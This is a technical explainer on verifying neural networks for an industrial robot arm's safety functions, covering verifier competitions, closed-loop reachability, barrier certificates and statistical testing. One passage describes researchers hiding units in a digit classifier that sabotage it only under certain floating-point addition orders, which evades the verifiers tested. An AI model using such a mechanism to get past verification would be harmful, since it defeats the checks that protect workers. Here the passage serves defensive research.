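With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

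Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, but the choice of slope affects how tight the final bound is. Slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second give y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1. Slope 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically, in small steps much like those of training, to make the final bound as tight as it can.

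Splitting the range at x = 0 also works. Between 0 and 1, the first unit passes on x and the second gives 0, so interval arithmetic alone shows that y ≤ 1. Between −1 and 0 the two units swap roles, and the bound is again 1.

Larger networks usually need linear bounds and splitting together. One example is y = 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), again with x between −1 and 1. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. The best linear bounds over the whole range give y ≤ 1.5, so they cannot prove a limit such as y ≤ 1.2. After a split at x = 0, the output on the left is exactly 0, and linear bounds on the right give y ≤ 1.

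Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Calculate bounds on the output over the whole of D. If they lie inside P, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split the problem into two parts.
4. Repeat the procedure on each part. The property holds if it holds on every part.

For a network with few inputs, verifiers often split the range of an input, as above. An image has too many inputs for that, so they split on a unit in the network instead, treating "on" and "off" as separate problems. Graphics processors can compute bounds for many parts at once, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on using them to run branch and bound with linear bounds.

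### Soundness, completeness and the cost of certainty

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound because the range it computes always contains the true range, but it is incomplete, since it could not prove y ≤ 1.5. Branch and bound on ReLU units can be complete, because once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula that a solver can handle exactly.

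Proving a property of a network may take longer than anyone is willing to wait. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete, which Szász and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But every known method of finding one, or of showing that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A method that was always fast could be adapted to solve thousands of other problems quickly, such as drawing up timetables, for which no one has found a method that is always fast.

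One of the contest's benchmarks, by Edoardo Manino, shows why verification is difficult. It turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks for an assignment of true or false to up to 100 variables that satisfies every clause in a list. Each network input is a number between 0 and 1 that represents one variable. Half of the network checks whether the clauses hold, and the other half checks whether every input is exactly 0 or 1. Inputs that pass both checks exist only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would solve all such puzzles quickly.

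The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, and three tools solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles in 2025. The result therefore gives an engineer little indication of how long a particular network will take to verify. The engineer has to run the verification to find out.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft on turns. Engineers have replaced its lookup tables with 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the weights and constants set by training). Each network's five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. Each of its five outputs is a score for one piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

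Because the inputs have physical meanings, Katz and colleagues could define ten properties in 2017 over whole regions of airspace instead of the surroundings of single samples. One property requires the score for "no turn needed" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This work led to 186 verification problems, with four of the properties applied to all 45 networks and six to one network each. Solving them originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

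In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems in the VNN-COMP benchmark for ACAS Xu neural networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example for users of a commercial toolbox.

The proofs cover only the properties that somebody specified. In 2026, the contest added 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to every one. The proofs also cover only the advice the networks give. Whether two aircraft that follow this advice stay apart depends on how they move, so proving that they do requires verifying the network and the machine together.

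### How far the tools have come

VNN-COMP, the contest that Kaulen and colleagues report on, has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong result loses 150, and no answer scores zero. If two tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it.

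Seven tools competed in 2025, and the main track had 2,699 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575, or 95 percent, and NeuralSAT came second with 90 percent. These figures look better than they are, partly because a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters each, supplied 1,080 of the problems. Without it, the winner's share is 92 percent. The figures also count disproved properties as solved, and 1,082 of the winner's results were counterexamples.

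The results of July 2026 are similar, although the main track now included several harder benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again with 94 percent. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92 percent and had no result marked wrong. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then calculated linear bounds without splitting, still solved 46 percent, so someone with no special expertise could solve nearly half the problems.

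The networks range widely in size. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four benchmarks, as problems proved, disproved and left open.

| Network | Parameters | Input values | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 / 47 / 0 | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 125 / 0 / 75 | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 / 38 / 25 | 139 / 38 / 23 |
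| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 / 1 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 0 |

VGGNet16, the largest network, has no open problems, while the transformers, which are two thousand times smaller, have the most. A network's size affects the difficulty less than the number of units a permitted change can switch on or off. VGGNet16 sorts photographs into categories, and each of its 18 problems concerns one photograph. In some problems only one pixel may change, which probably leaves most units in a known state, and in others every pixel may change slightly. The tools have proved that a handful of photographs keep their labels under small changes, but nothing about how VGGNet16 behaves on photographs in general.

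The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The proposers shrank them to two or three layers, which left them about 60 percent accurate on 32-by-32-pixel images, and allowed brightness changes of only one step. They also removed images that a simple verifier could already prove, so the share of unresolved cases overstates how hard a typical image is to verify.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems in 2026. The contest can't show whether those proofs are correct, because a false proof is penalized only when another tool produces a counterexample. The people who proposed the problems had already removed most of the images for which a search could find one.

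The benchmark most similar to the arm's camera system uses a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. For each problem, a verifier must prove that at least one detection still reports the right object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the picture. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems in 2026. The benchmark's pictures measure 52 by 52 pixels, while those from the arm's camera have more than a hundred times as many pixels.

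Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small pictures into ten categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. For changes of up to two brightness steps, one network labelled 84 percent of the pictures correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 66 percent. For changes of up to eight steps, a network of the same design reached only 57 and 35 percent. Failing to detect a person is a different error from mislabelling a picture, so these figures do not carry over directly to the arm. But the arm may miss only one approach in two million, and a certified accuracy of 66 percent is far too low to support that.

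### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers can themselves have bugs. The 2025 contest included 50 problems with false properties, whose counterexamples the proposers had hidden where an ordinary search is unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and another tool, CORA, reported 18 as proved. Both tools received points for these incorrect results.

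In 2026 the organisers marked 94 of NeuralSAT's results as wrong or unsupported, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. Even α,β-CROWN had one. Soundness is a property of a method's mathematics, but an engineer who relies on a proof for a safety function also relies on thousands of lines of code. It would help to require tools to write out each proof so that a separate, much simpler program could check it, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

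### The network in the proof and the network on the machine

Even a correct proof usually assumes that the network f adds and multiplies exactly. The processor that runs the network stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every step, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 cannot be represented and rounds to 2⁵³. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the same sum gives 1.

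A single unit in a network may add up thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together, and on parallel processors it can vary from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretically sound verifier, which is right about the exact f, from a practically sound one, which is right about every result the deployed program can produce.

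To show that the difference matters, they took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a few units that compute sums like the one above. The added units have no effect when such a sum comes out one way, and the network is 98.11 percent accurate. When it comes out the other way, the units reduce accuracy to 0.11 percent. On a graphics processor, one of these networks worked correctly when it processed ten images at a time but failed when it processed one.

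Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on five such networks. Every configuration detected the easiest of the hidden mechanisms, but all ten missed those that react to the precision of the arithmetic and the one that reacts to a rare order of addition. The researchers tried eight computing environments, and none produced that order. They argue that a sound verifier should still detect this last mechanism, since a user can seldom rule out an order.

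Training without malicious intent is very unlikely to produce units of this kind, so the attack matters mainly when a manufacturer buys a network from a supplier it has no reason to trust. A milder form of the problem arises without an attacker. In the 2025 contest, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another. For 2026, the organisers specified which software version would be used to check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues concede that inputs very close to the boundary still have no verdict that holds for every implementation.

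Several remedies exist, and all of them restrict how the network may run:

- **Fix the order.** Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic does cover the deployed result if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order, with the same precision and rounding.
- **Use fixed-point numbers.** These have a set number of digits after the point, which makes it possible to put a firm limit on the rounding error.
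- **Demand a margin.** The engineer can require the right score to win by more than rounding could ever change it. Someone still has to calculate that limit for the actual program.
- **Verify the program itself.** *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) sets out 912 test problems written in the programming language C, with the rounding included, and tries eight general software verifiers on them. The largest network has 170,000 parameters.

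Rounding is one part of what *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the implementation gap. A compiler, which translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, may merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. Engineers also often shrink a network to fit a small controller by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer digits. If weights are stored in steps of 1/128, for example, 0.1234 becomes 0.125. These small changes produce a different network, so the engineer has to verify the quantised version.

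Hardware faults can change far more. If the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 in the 32-bit format flips in memory, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Proofs about the original weights don't cover the altered network. Machine builders are at least familiar with this problem. The safety controller can regularly check the stored weights against a checksum and stop the arm if they differ, which counts towards diagnostic coverage like any other self-test. Some verifiers can also prove that a property still holds after small changes to the weights, but those proofs don't cover a change as large as this one.

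### What a robustness proof says about the arm

Suppose the network detects a worker in a grey overall walking towards the arm in one sample image. A verifier then proves that the network would still detect the worker if each pixel value changed by up to one brightness step. If the deployed program matches the verified one, disturbances of that size cannot make it miss this worker in this position. The proof is useful because it rules out one way a detector can fail for no visible reason.

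The camera takes its next image a twentieth of a second later, when the worker has moved 80 mm, or about five pixels. If the worker's overalls have a brightness of 90 and the floor 140, the pixels along the worker's outline have changed by 50 steps. The proof covers changes of at most one step, so it doesn't apply to the new image.

Enlarging ε does not solve this. With ε at 25 steps, D includes an image in which the worker's overall has brightened to 115 and the floor has darkened to 115, leaving a uniform grey in which the worker is invisible. A good network should report that nobody is there, so the verifier would correctly find a counterexample. If it found a proof instead, the network would be reporting people on an empty floor.

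A better set D is based on changes that occur in practice. One contest benchmark uses images of objects in a room and allows for small camera movements. In 2026, the leading tools proved the required property in 93 of its 100 problems and disproved it in 6. But the benchmark allows about 10 micrometres of movement in either direction, and a passing forklift could shake the arm's camera by more than that. Covering one metre of a worker's movement in one direction with intervals of the same width, about 20 micrometres, would take about 50,000 proofs for one person in one pose.

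Another approach places an image-generating network in front of the network being verified. In one benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. Verification tools must prove that the distance estimated from the generated image stays close to the distance given to the generator. For the arm, the inputs could describe a worker's position and pose and the lighting, so a single proof could cover a whole range of positions. The proof would hold only for images the generator can produce. If it cannot generate an image of a man under a tarpaulin, the proof does not cover that case, and only comparison with real camera images can show how much else is missing.

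A verifier may also be able to prove robustness around an image in which the network misses a worker, because robustness does not require the network to detect anyone. Even proofs around 10,000 well-chosen samples give no failure rate and contribute nothing to the PFHd calculation for PL d, because the next real image will almost certainly lie outside all 10,000 verified sets.

The planning network is much better suited to proof, because the engineer can choose a D that contains every combination of arm position, speed, load and distance to the nearest person that the machine can reach. The contest includes problems that cover the whole range of states for 12 small networks with two to six inputs. Three tools solved the problems for all 12 networks in 2026, and half of the properties were false.

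The simplest requirements do not need a proof. For example, one line of ordinary code after the network can cap the commanded speed at 250 mm/s. Verification is more useful for properties that such a limit cannot enforce, such as monotonicity, where the commanded speed never rises as the nearest person gets closer. Even then, the proof does not establish that the reported distance is correct. If the camera network misses a person, the planner can meet its specification and still drive the arm into them.

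## Proving properties of the network and the machine together

A network that controls a machine works in a loop. It reads the machine's state, gives a command, and then reads the resulting state. Closed-loop verification is the attempt to prove that the machine stays safe over many rounds of this loop. The previous section covered open-loop verification, where a proof applies to a single pass through the network.

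A network can satisfy its own property in every state and still drive a machine into someone. Suppose an arm's planning network must command a stop whenever the nearest person is within 1 m, and a verifier proves that it always does. Ignoring the separate safety stop, suppose the arm moves at 2 m/s towards a worker who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. When the gap reaches 1 m, the camera, network and controller take 0.25 seconds to react, while the gap shrinks by 0.9 m. The brakes need another 0.25 seconds, but only 0.1 m is left, so the arm hits the worker while still moving at almost 1.8 m/s. The threshold should have been 1.55 m. No analysis of the network alone could show this, because the safe distance depends on the brakes and on how fast people walk.

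*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) similarly argues that finding the failures of a vision network in isolation does not show whether the whole system is safe. One wrong output may be harmless if the next image corrects it in time.

### Following every possible motion

Reachability analysis calculates all the states a machine can get into from a given set of starting states. It works in small time steps:

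1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box that gives each variable a lower and an upper limit.
2. Bound the commands the network can give anywhere in that box, using bound propagation.
3. From the machine's equations of motion, calculate a new box that contains every state the machine can be in one time step later.
4. Check whether the new box overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new box, until the time horizon ends.

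If no box overlaps the unsafe states, no motion from the starting set reaches them. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that calculating the exact set of next states is generally intractable, so tools calculate a larger set guaranteed to contain it. An overlap may therefore occur even if no motion reaches the unsafe states.

A small example shows how false alarms arise. The arm approaches the machine tool from somewhere between 1 and 2 m away. Its planner has learned to command a speed equal to the remaining gap, so 1 m/s at 1 m and 2 m/s at 2 m. With time steps of half a second:

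new gap = gap − 0.5 × speed

The gap halves in every step, so the arm never hits the tool. As before, however, interval arithmetic ignores the link between the gap and the speed, and here it combines the smallest gap with the highest speed. Both values lie between 1 and 2, so it puts the new gap between 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 and 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. After the second step, the interval runs from −0.75 to 1.5 m, which includes a collision. The interval grows by half in each step and would be nearly 58 m wide after ten steps, when the true range is 1 mm wide.

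Splitting the starting set into five pieces, each 0.2 m wide, removes the false alarm, because the piece with the smallest gaps ends up between 0.05 and 0.5 m after two steps. But each piece still widens by half at every step, so a longer run needs many more pieces. Keeping the relation between speed and gap works better. If the verification tool substitutes the formula for speed into the gap update, it gets new gap = 0.5 × gap, which is exact for any number of steps. Real networks are less simple, but linear bounds carried from one time step to the next preserve part of the relation.

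Boxes cause a second kind of growth, called the wrapping effect. If a motion turns a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and the next step has to start from that larger box. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, suspect this is why their box-based program CLIPPER did worse than CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, on steered vehicles.

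Splitting also takes much more computation as the number of variables rises. Ten pieces per variable make 10,000 boxes for four variables and a trillion for twelve. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds a backward calculation, from a set of end states to the states that lead there, to reduce this work. CLIPPER can split the set at later time steps as well as at the start. On two test problems, this made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set into the same number of pieces.

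### A car that keeps its distance

ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for verification tools, with a category for machines controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes that category's 12 benchmarks, including an adaptive cruise control.

The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it reads the car's speed, the set speed, the desired time gap, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed, and it outputs an acceleration command. A car doesn't follow such a command at once. Its actual acceleration a approaches the commanded value c according to:

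da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001 v²

The last term is air drag, and v is the car's speed. At the start, the cars are 79 to 100 m apart, with the front car driving at 32.0 to 32.2 m/s and the controlled car at 30.0 to 30.2 m/s. The front car then receives a braking command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars in metres must be at least 10 + 1.4 v, where v is the speed of the controlled car. At 30 m/s, that is 52 m.

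A tool starts with a box that bounds the position, speed and acceleration of each of the two cars. In each of 50 rounds, it bounds the network's command and moves both cars forward. It checks that the enclosure of the distance between the cars stays above the enclosure of the required distance. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

The property is fairly easy to satisfy. In five seconds, the car in front slows to about 23 m/s and covers about 139 m. A following car that held 30.2 m/s would cover 151 m, so it would still be 67 m behind even from the smallest starting distance. The proof mainly rules out a network that accelerates when it should not. It covers only those five seconds, and the car in front is still braking when they end.

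### What the tools could and could not prove

The table gives the results Sasaki and colleagues report for 2026, with times in seconds. "False" means the tool found a motion that breaks the requirement, "open" means it reached no result, and a dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.12 | proved, 0.49 |
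| Cart on a spring, 3 networks | 3 proved, 2.4–9.0 | 3 proved, 2.9–7.1 | 2 proved, 0.04 each | 3 proved, 0.12–66 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Aircraft avoidance, 8 cases | 3 proved, 5 false, under 0.3 | 3 proved, 5 false, under 0.4 | – | 2 proved, 2 false, under 0.03 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.65 | false, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first network | open | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
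| Double pendulum, second network | false, 5.6 | false, 1.2 | – | false, 0.39 |
| Airplane | false, 6.8 | false, 6.1 | – | false, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | open |
| Navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | open |
| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
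| Spacecraft docking | open | – | – | open |
| Pole balanced on a cart | proved in part, 227 | open | – | – |

For attitude control, the report's own table marks immrax's result as false, while its text describes the property as proved.

Two benchmarks remain unsolved for their full sets of starting states. In the docking task, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, which makes the limit curved and hard to check with enclosures. Simulations look safe, but CORA's enclosure grows too large to be useful. JuliaReach found a proof only after halving the range of starting speeds in both directions. In the cart-pole task, the controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the enclosure can grow over 500 rounds. CORA proved the property for a starting set with each of four variables cut to 40 percent of its range, which is less than 3 percent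 of the original set by volume.

The way a network is trained can matter more than the choice of tool. The two navigation networks are the same size and have the same task, steering a small robot around an obstacle. The first was trained in the ordinary way, and the second was trained on whole sets of states at a time to make it less sensitive to small differences. CORA took 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

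The tools reached opposite verdicts on the single pendulum, and both are right because they rest on different assumptions about timing. Three tools modelled the network as giving a command every 0.05 seconds, with the motor holding it in between, and proved that the pendulum reaches its target range in time. immrax modelled the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption a simulation from one corner of the starting set misses the deadline. Since a faster reaction can make the controller fail, a proof has to use the timing of the real machine. CLIPPER simplifies time differently, by calculating the machine's state only at separate instants. It solved 10 of the 12 problems in the 2025 competition this way, but those results do not cover the motion between the instants.

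Progress has been slow. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks with five tools, and the four tools that returned in 2026 proved and disproved essentially the same properties. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time for the first double pendulum network from 40 minutes to 14. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, far fewer than in the image networks that verifiers can handle in isolation.

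### Certificates

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period, such as five seconds, but a certificate can cover all future time. The certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of the machine. If that number always changes in the required way, the machine must be stable or safe.

A Lyapunov function proves that a machine settles at a target. It must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every motion. In the earlier example of the arm approaching the machine tool, the gap is a Lyapunov function because it halves in every step.

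A barrier function proves that a machine never enters an unsafe state. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the formal conditions. For a function B they amount to this:

- B is zero or positive in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero or positive, some permitted command makes dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

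The third condition allows B to decrease while it is large but not once it reaches zero, so a machine that uses such commands never enters the states where B is negative.

For the arm and an approaching worker, let d be the gap, v the arm's speed and b its deceleration under full braking. A suitable function is:

B = d − v²/(2b) − 1.6 v/b

The second term is the distance the arm travels while braking, and the third is the distance the worker walks in that time. Contact with a stationary arm counts as harmless, so the conditions need to hold only while the arm moves. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by v + 1.6 metres per second, and the sum of the second and third terms shrinks at the same rate. B therefore stays constant, which satisfies the third condition. With b = 8 m/s², an arm moving at 2 m/s needs a gap of 0.65 m. The quarter of a second before the brakes act adds 0.9 m, which gives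 the 1.55 m from the first example.

A more obvious candidate, B = d − 0.5, expresses the rule "stay half a metre away", but it fails. When the gap is exactly 0.5 m and the arm is moving, no command can keep the gap from shrinking at that moment, because brakes affect the distance only by reducing the speed.

Checking a candidate is easier than finding one, because there are infinitely many functions to choose from and no general recipe for picking a valid one. To check a given function, a verifier only has to consider each state and its immediate change, without computing enclosures that grow from round to round. A sound checker rejects any invalid candidate, so candidates can come from any source. Many researchers train a neural network to be the certificate. According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Chang and colleagues popularised training a Lyapunov function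 together with the controller while a second program searches for states that violate the conditions. The developers can add those states to the training data and train again. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificates, and SMT solvers and the proof checker Lean verify them.

Checking can still take a long time. Vertovec and colleagues call it the main computational bottleneck for learned barrier functions, because solvers that work with the exact formula scale poorly to large networks. They replace the network and its slope with linear upper and lower bounds, which lets them check larger networks. The developers of α,β-CROWN told Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique had cut the time for checking learned Lyapunov functions by more than half.

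### Putting a camera in the loop

All these proofs assume that the controller receives numbers such as distance and speed. If it receives camera images instead, step 2 of the analysis needs the set of images the camera could take in the machine states that step 3 produces. No equation gives that set, so researchers usually replace the camera with an image-generating network like the one in the previous section.

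Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a neural network controller together with the aircraft it steers along a runway. Their generator network takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two noise inputs for variations such as how visible the centre-line dashes are, and produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels. Connecting the generator to the controller creates one network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and calculated which cells the aircraft could move to next. They proved that an aircraft starting on the runway, with its heading within 10 degrees of straight, gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

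Katz and colleagues tested how much a proof limited to generated images leaves out by calculating the distance from each of their 10,000 training images to the nearest image the generator could make. The test showed that an alternative generator left out large parts of the centre line. But the training images all came from a flight simulator and covered only one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the test can't show what happens in rain or at night.

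Noise inputs make the proof harder because the verifier has to allow for every value they can take. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed these inputs, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. On four simulated machines, the resulting bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. However, the proof covers less variation. If a generator for the arm's camera took only a worker's position as input, it would show every worker in the same clothes and light, and the proof would cover only that clothing and lighting.

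Even with this simplification, the camera remains the main difficulty. Geng and colleagues attribute an average of 67 to 78 percent of the excess size of their enclosures to the image part. For a car braking behind a stopped one, their method left 56 percent of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds. The car's images contained 9,216 numbers each, a hundredth of what the arm's camera delivers. The researchers state that their certificates hold only for the loop with the generator in it, and that transferring them to the real system is future work.

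### When the machine no longer matches the model

Even a correct closed-loop proof applies only if the machine behaves as the model assumes. The barrier function above assumes that the arm brakes at 8 m/s². If the brakes wear and lose a fifth of their force, or the factory switches to castings that increase the moving mass by a quarter, the deceleration falls to 6.4 m/s². A separation of 0.65 m between the arm and a worker still satisfies the old certificate, but the arm now needs 0.81 m to stop safely and hits the worker at about 0.55 m/s.

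A designer can guard against this by giving the model a range of decelerations, say 6 to 8.5 m/s², and proving safety for all of them. A model is called reachset-conformant if its range is wide enough that the set of motions it predicts contains every motion of the real machine. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the machine. Engineers can't observe every motion of a real machine, so they approximate the condition with measurements. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) describes the test, in which engineers run the machine with known commands and check that every measurement lies inside the predicted set at every moment. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends the test to robots whose motion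 changes abruptly when they touch something.

A model can pass this test and still be wrong about conditions that nobody measured. A hundred stops with new brakes and light castings don't show how the arm stops with worn brakes. The arm's owner would have to repeat the measurement at intervals, and a single stop slower than the model allows would invalidate the proof.

Most of the evidence for closed-loop proofs comes from simulation, including all the ARCH-COMP benchmarks and both camera studies. In a recent exception, *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested their models on a physical test bench for car brakes. One model covered all the operating conditions and hardware variants they tried. When a part changes, they widen the model's range as a precaution, then recalibrate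 the model with new measurements instead of rebuilding it. They also prove that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole. For a machine with four parts and three possible suppliers for each, engineers would analyse 12 parts instead of 81 complete machines. However, a car's brakes are simpler than a robot arm with changing loads, and the guarantee is statistical because it comes from a limited number of measurements.

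The proof also assumes that the system begins in the starting set, and this assumption can fail. If a worker can step out from behind the machine tool and be 0.4 m from an arm moving at 2 m/s, B is negative from the start and the certificate guarantees nothing. The designer has to block that path or slow the arm near the corner.

Proofs also need assumptions about people. In the aircraft avoidance benchmark, the network advises a pilot, who can comply by choosing any of several accelerations. For the same network and an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, Sasaki and colleagues report a proof of safety if the pilot always picks the middle option, and a near-collision if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The arm's certificate assumes the worker walks at 1.6 m/s. If the worker runs at 3 m/s, the required gap rises from 0.65 to 1.0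 m, before counting the reaction time.

Small sensor errors are easy to include in the proof. If the camera locates people to within 50 mm, the designer adds 50 mm to the required gap. A margin doesn't help if the network misses a person altogether, so the proof has to assume that the network detects people in time.

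## Measuring how often a learned component fails

No proof can establish that the arm's network detects people in time, but an engineer can count how often it succeeds and fails as people approach the arm. These counts give a likely upper limit on how often the network will fail in future.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, call such a limit a statistical guarantee and write it as:

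P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here err is the chance that the network fails on its next input, ε is the bound on that chance, and 1 − δ is the confidence. The guarantee also depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use, which software engineers call the operational profile. For the arm, the guarantee might be that, with 95 percent confidence, the network misses at most one approach in two million, as long as workers, clothing, routes and lighting occur in the same mix as in the test. The 95 percent describes the test, which would pass a network worse than the limit at most one time in twenty.

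A statistical guarantee covers whatever inputs the factory produces but permits some failures, whereas a proof covers only the inputs in a stated set. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof, but argue for it because real environments are too uncertain for a guarantee without exceptions.

Test accuracy is only the share of right answers in one sample. A network that misses one approach in 10,000 on average still has a 37 percent chance of scoring 100 percent in a test of 10,000 approaches. At 95 percent confidence, a perfect score in that test shows only that the network misses at most about one approach in 3,300.

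### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). For 95 percent confidence, T must be long enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

To support a claim that it meets PL d's limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the arm has to run for 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure. For PL e's limit of 10⁻⁷, it has to run for 30 million hours.

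Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same rule for separate trials. If p is the tolerable chance of failure per trial, about 3/p failure-free trials are needed. Requiring 99.99 percent confidence raises the factor from 3 to 9.2.

With two approaches an hour, the arm's limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one miss in two million approaches, so the test needs 6 million approaches without a miss. With ten approaches an hour, the risk assessment would require PL e, which allows one miss in 100 million, and the test would need 300 million approaches without a miss. If the limit stayed at 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would allow one miss in 10 million, and the test would need 30 million.

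If the network misses one person during the test, the engineer has to ask how likely a network at the limit would be to produce at most one miss. The required number of approaches rises by more than half:

| Misses seen | Factor in place of 3 | Approaches needed for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.0 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 9.5 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 12.6 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 15.5 million |

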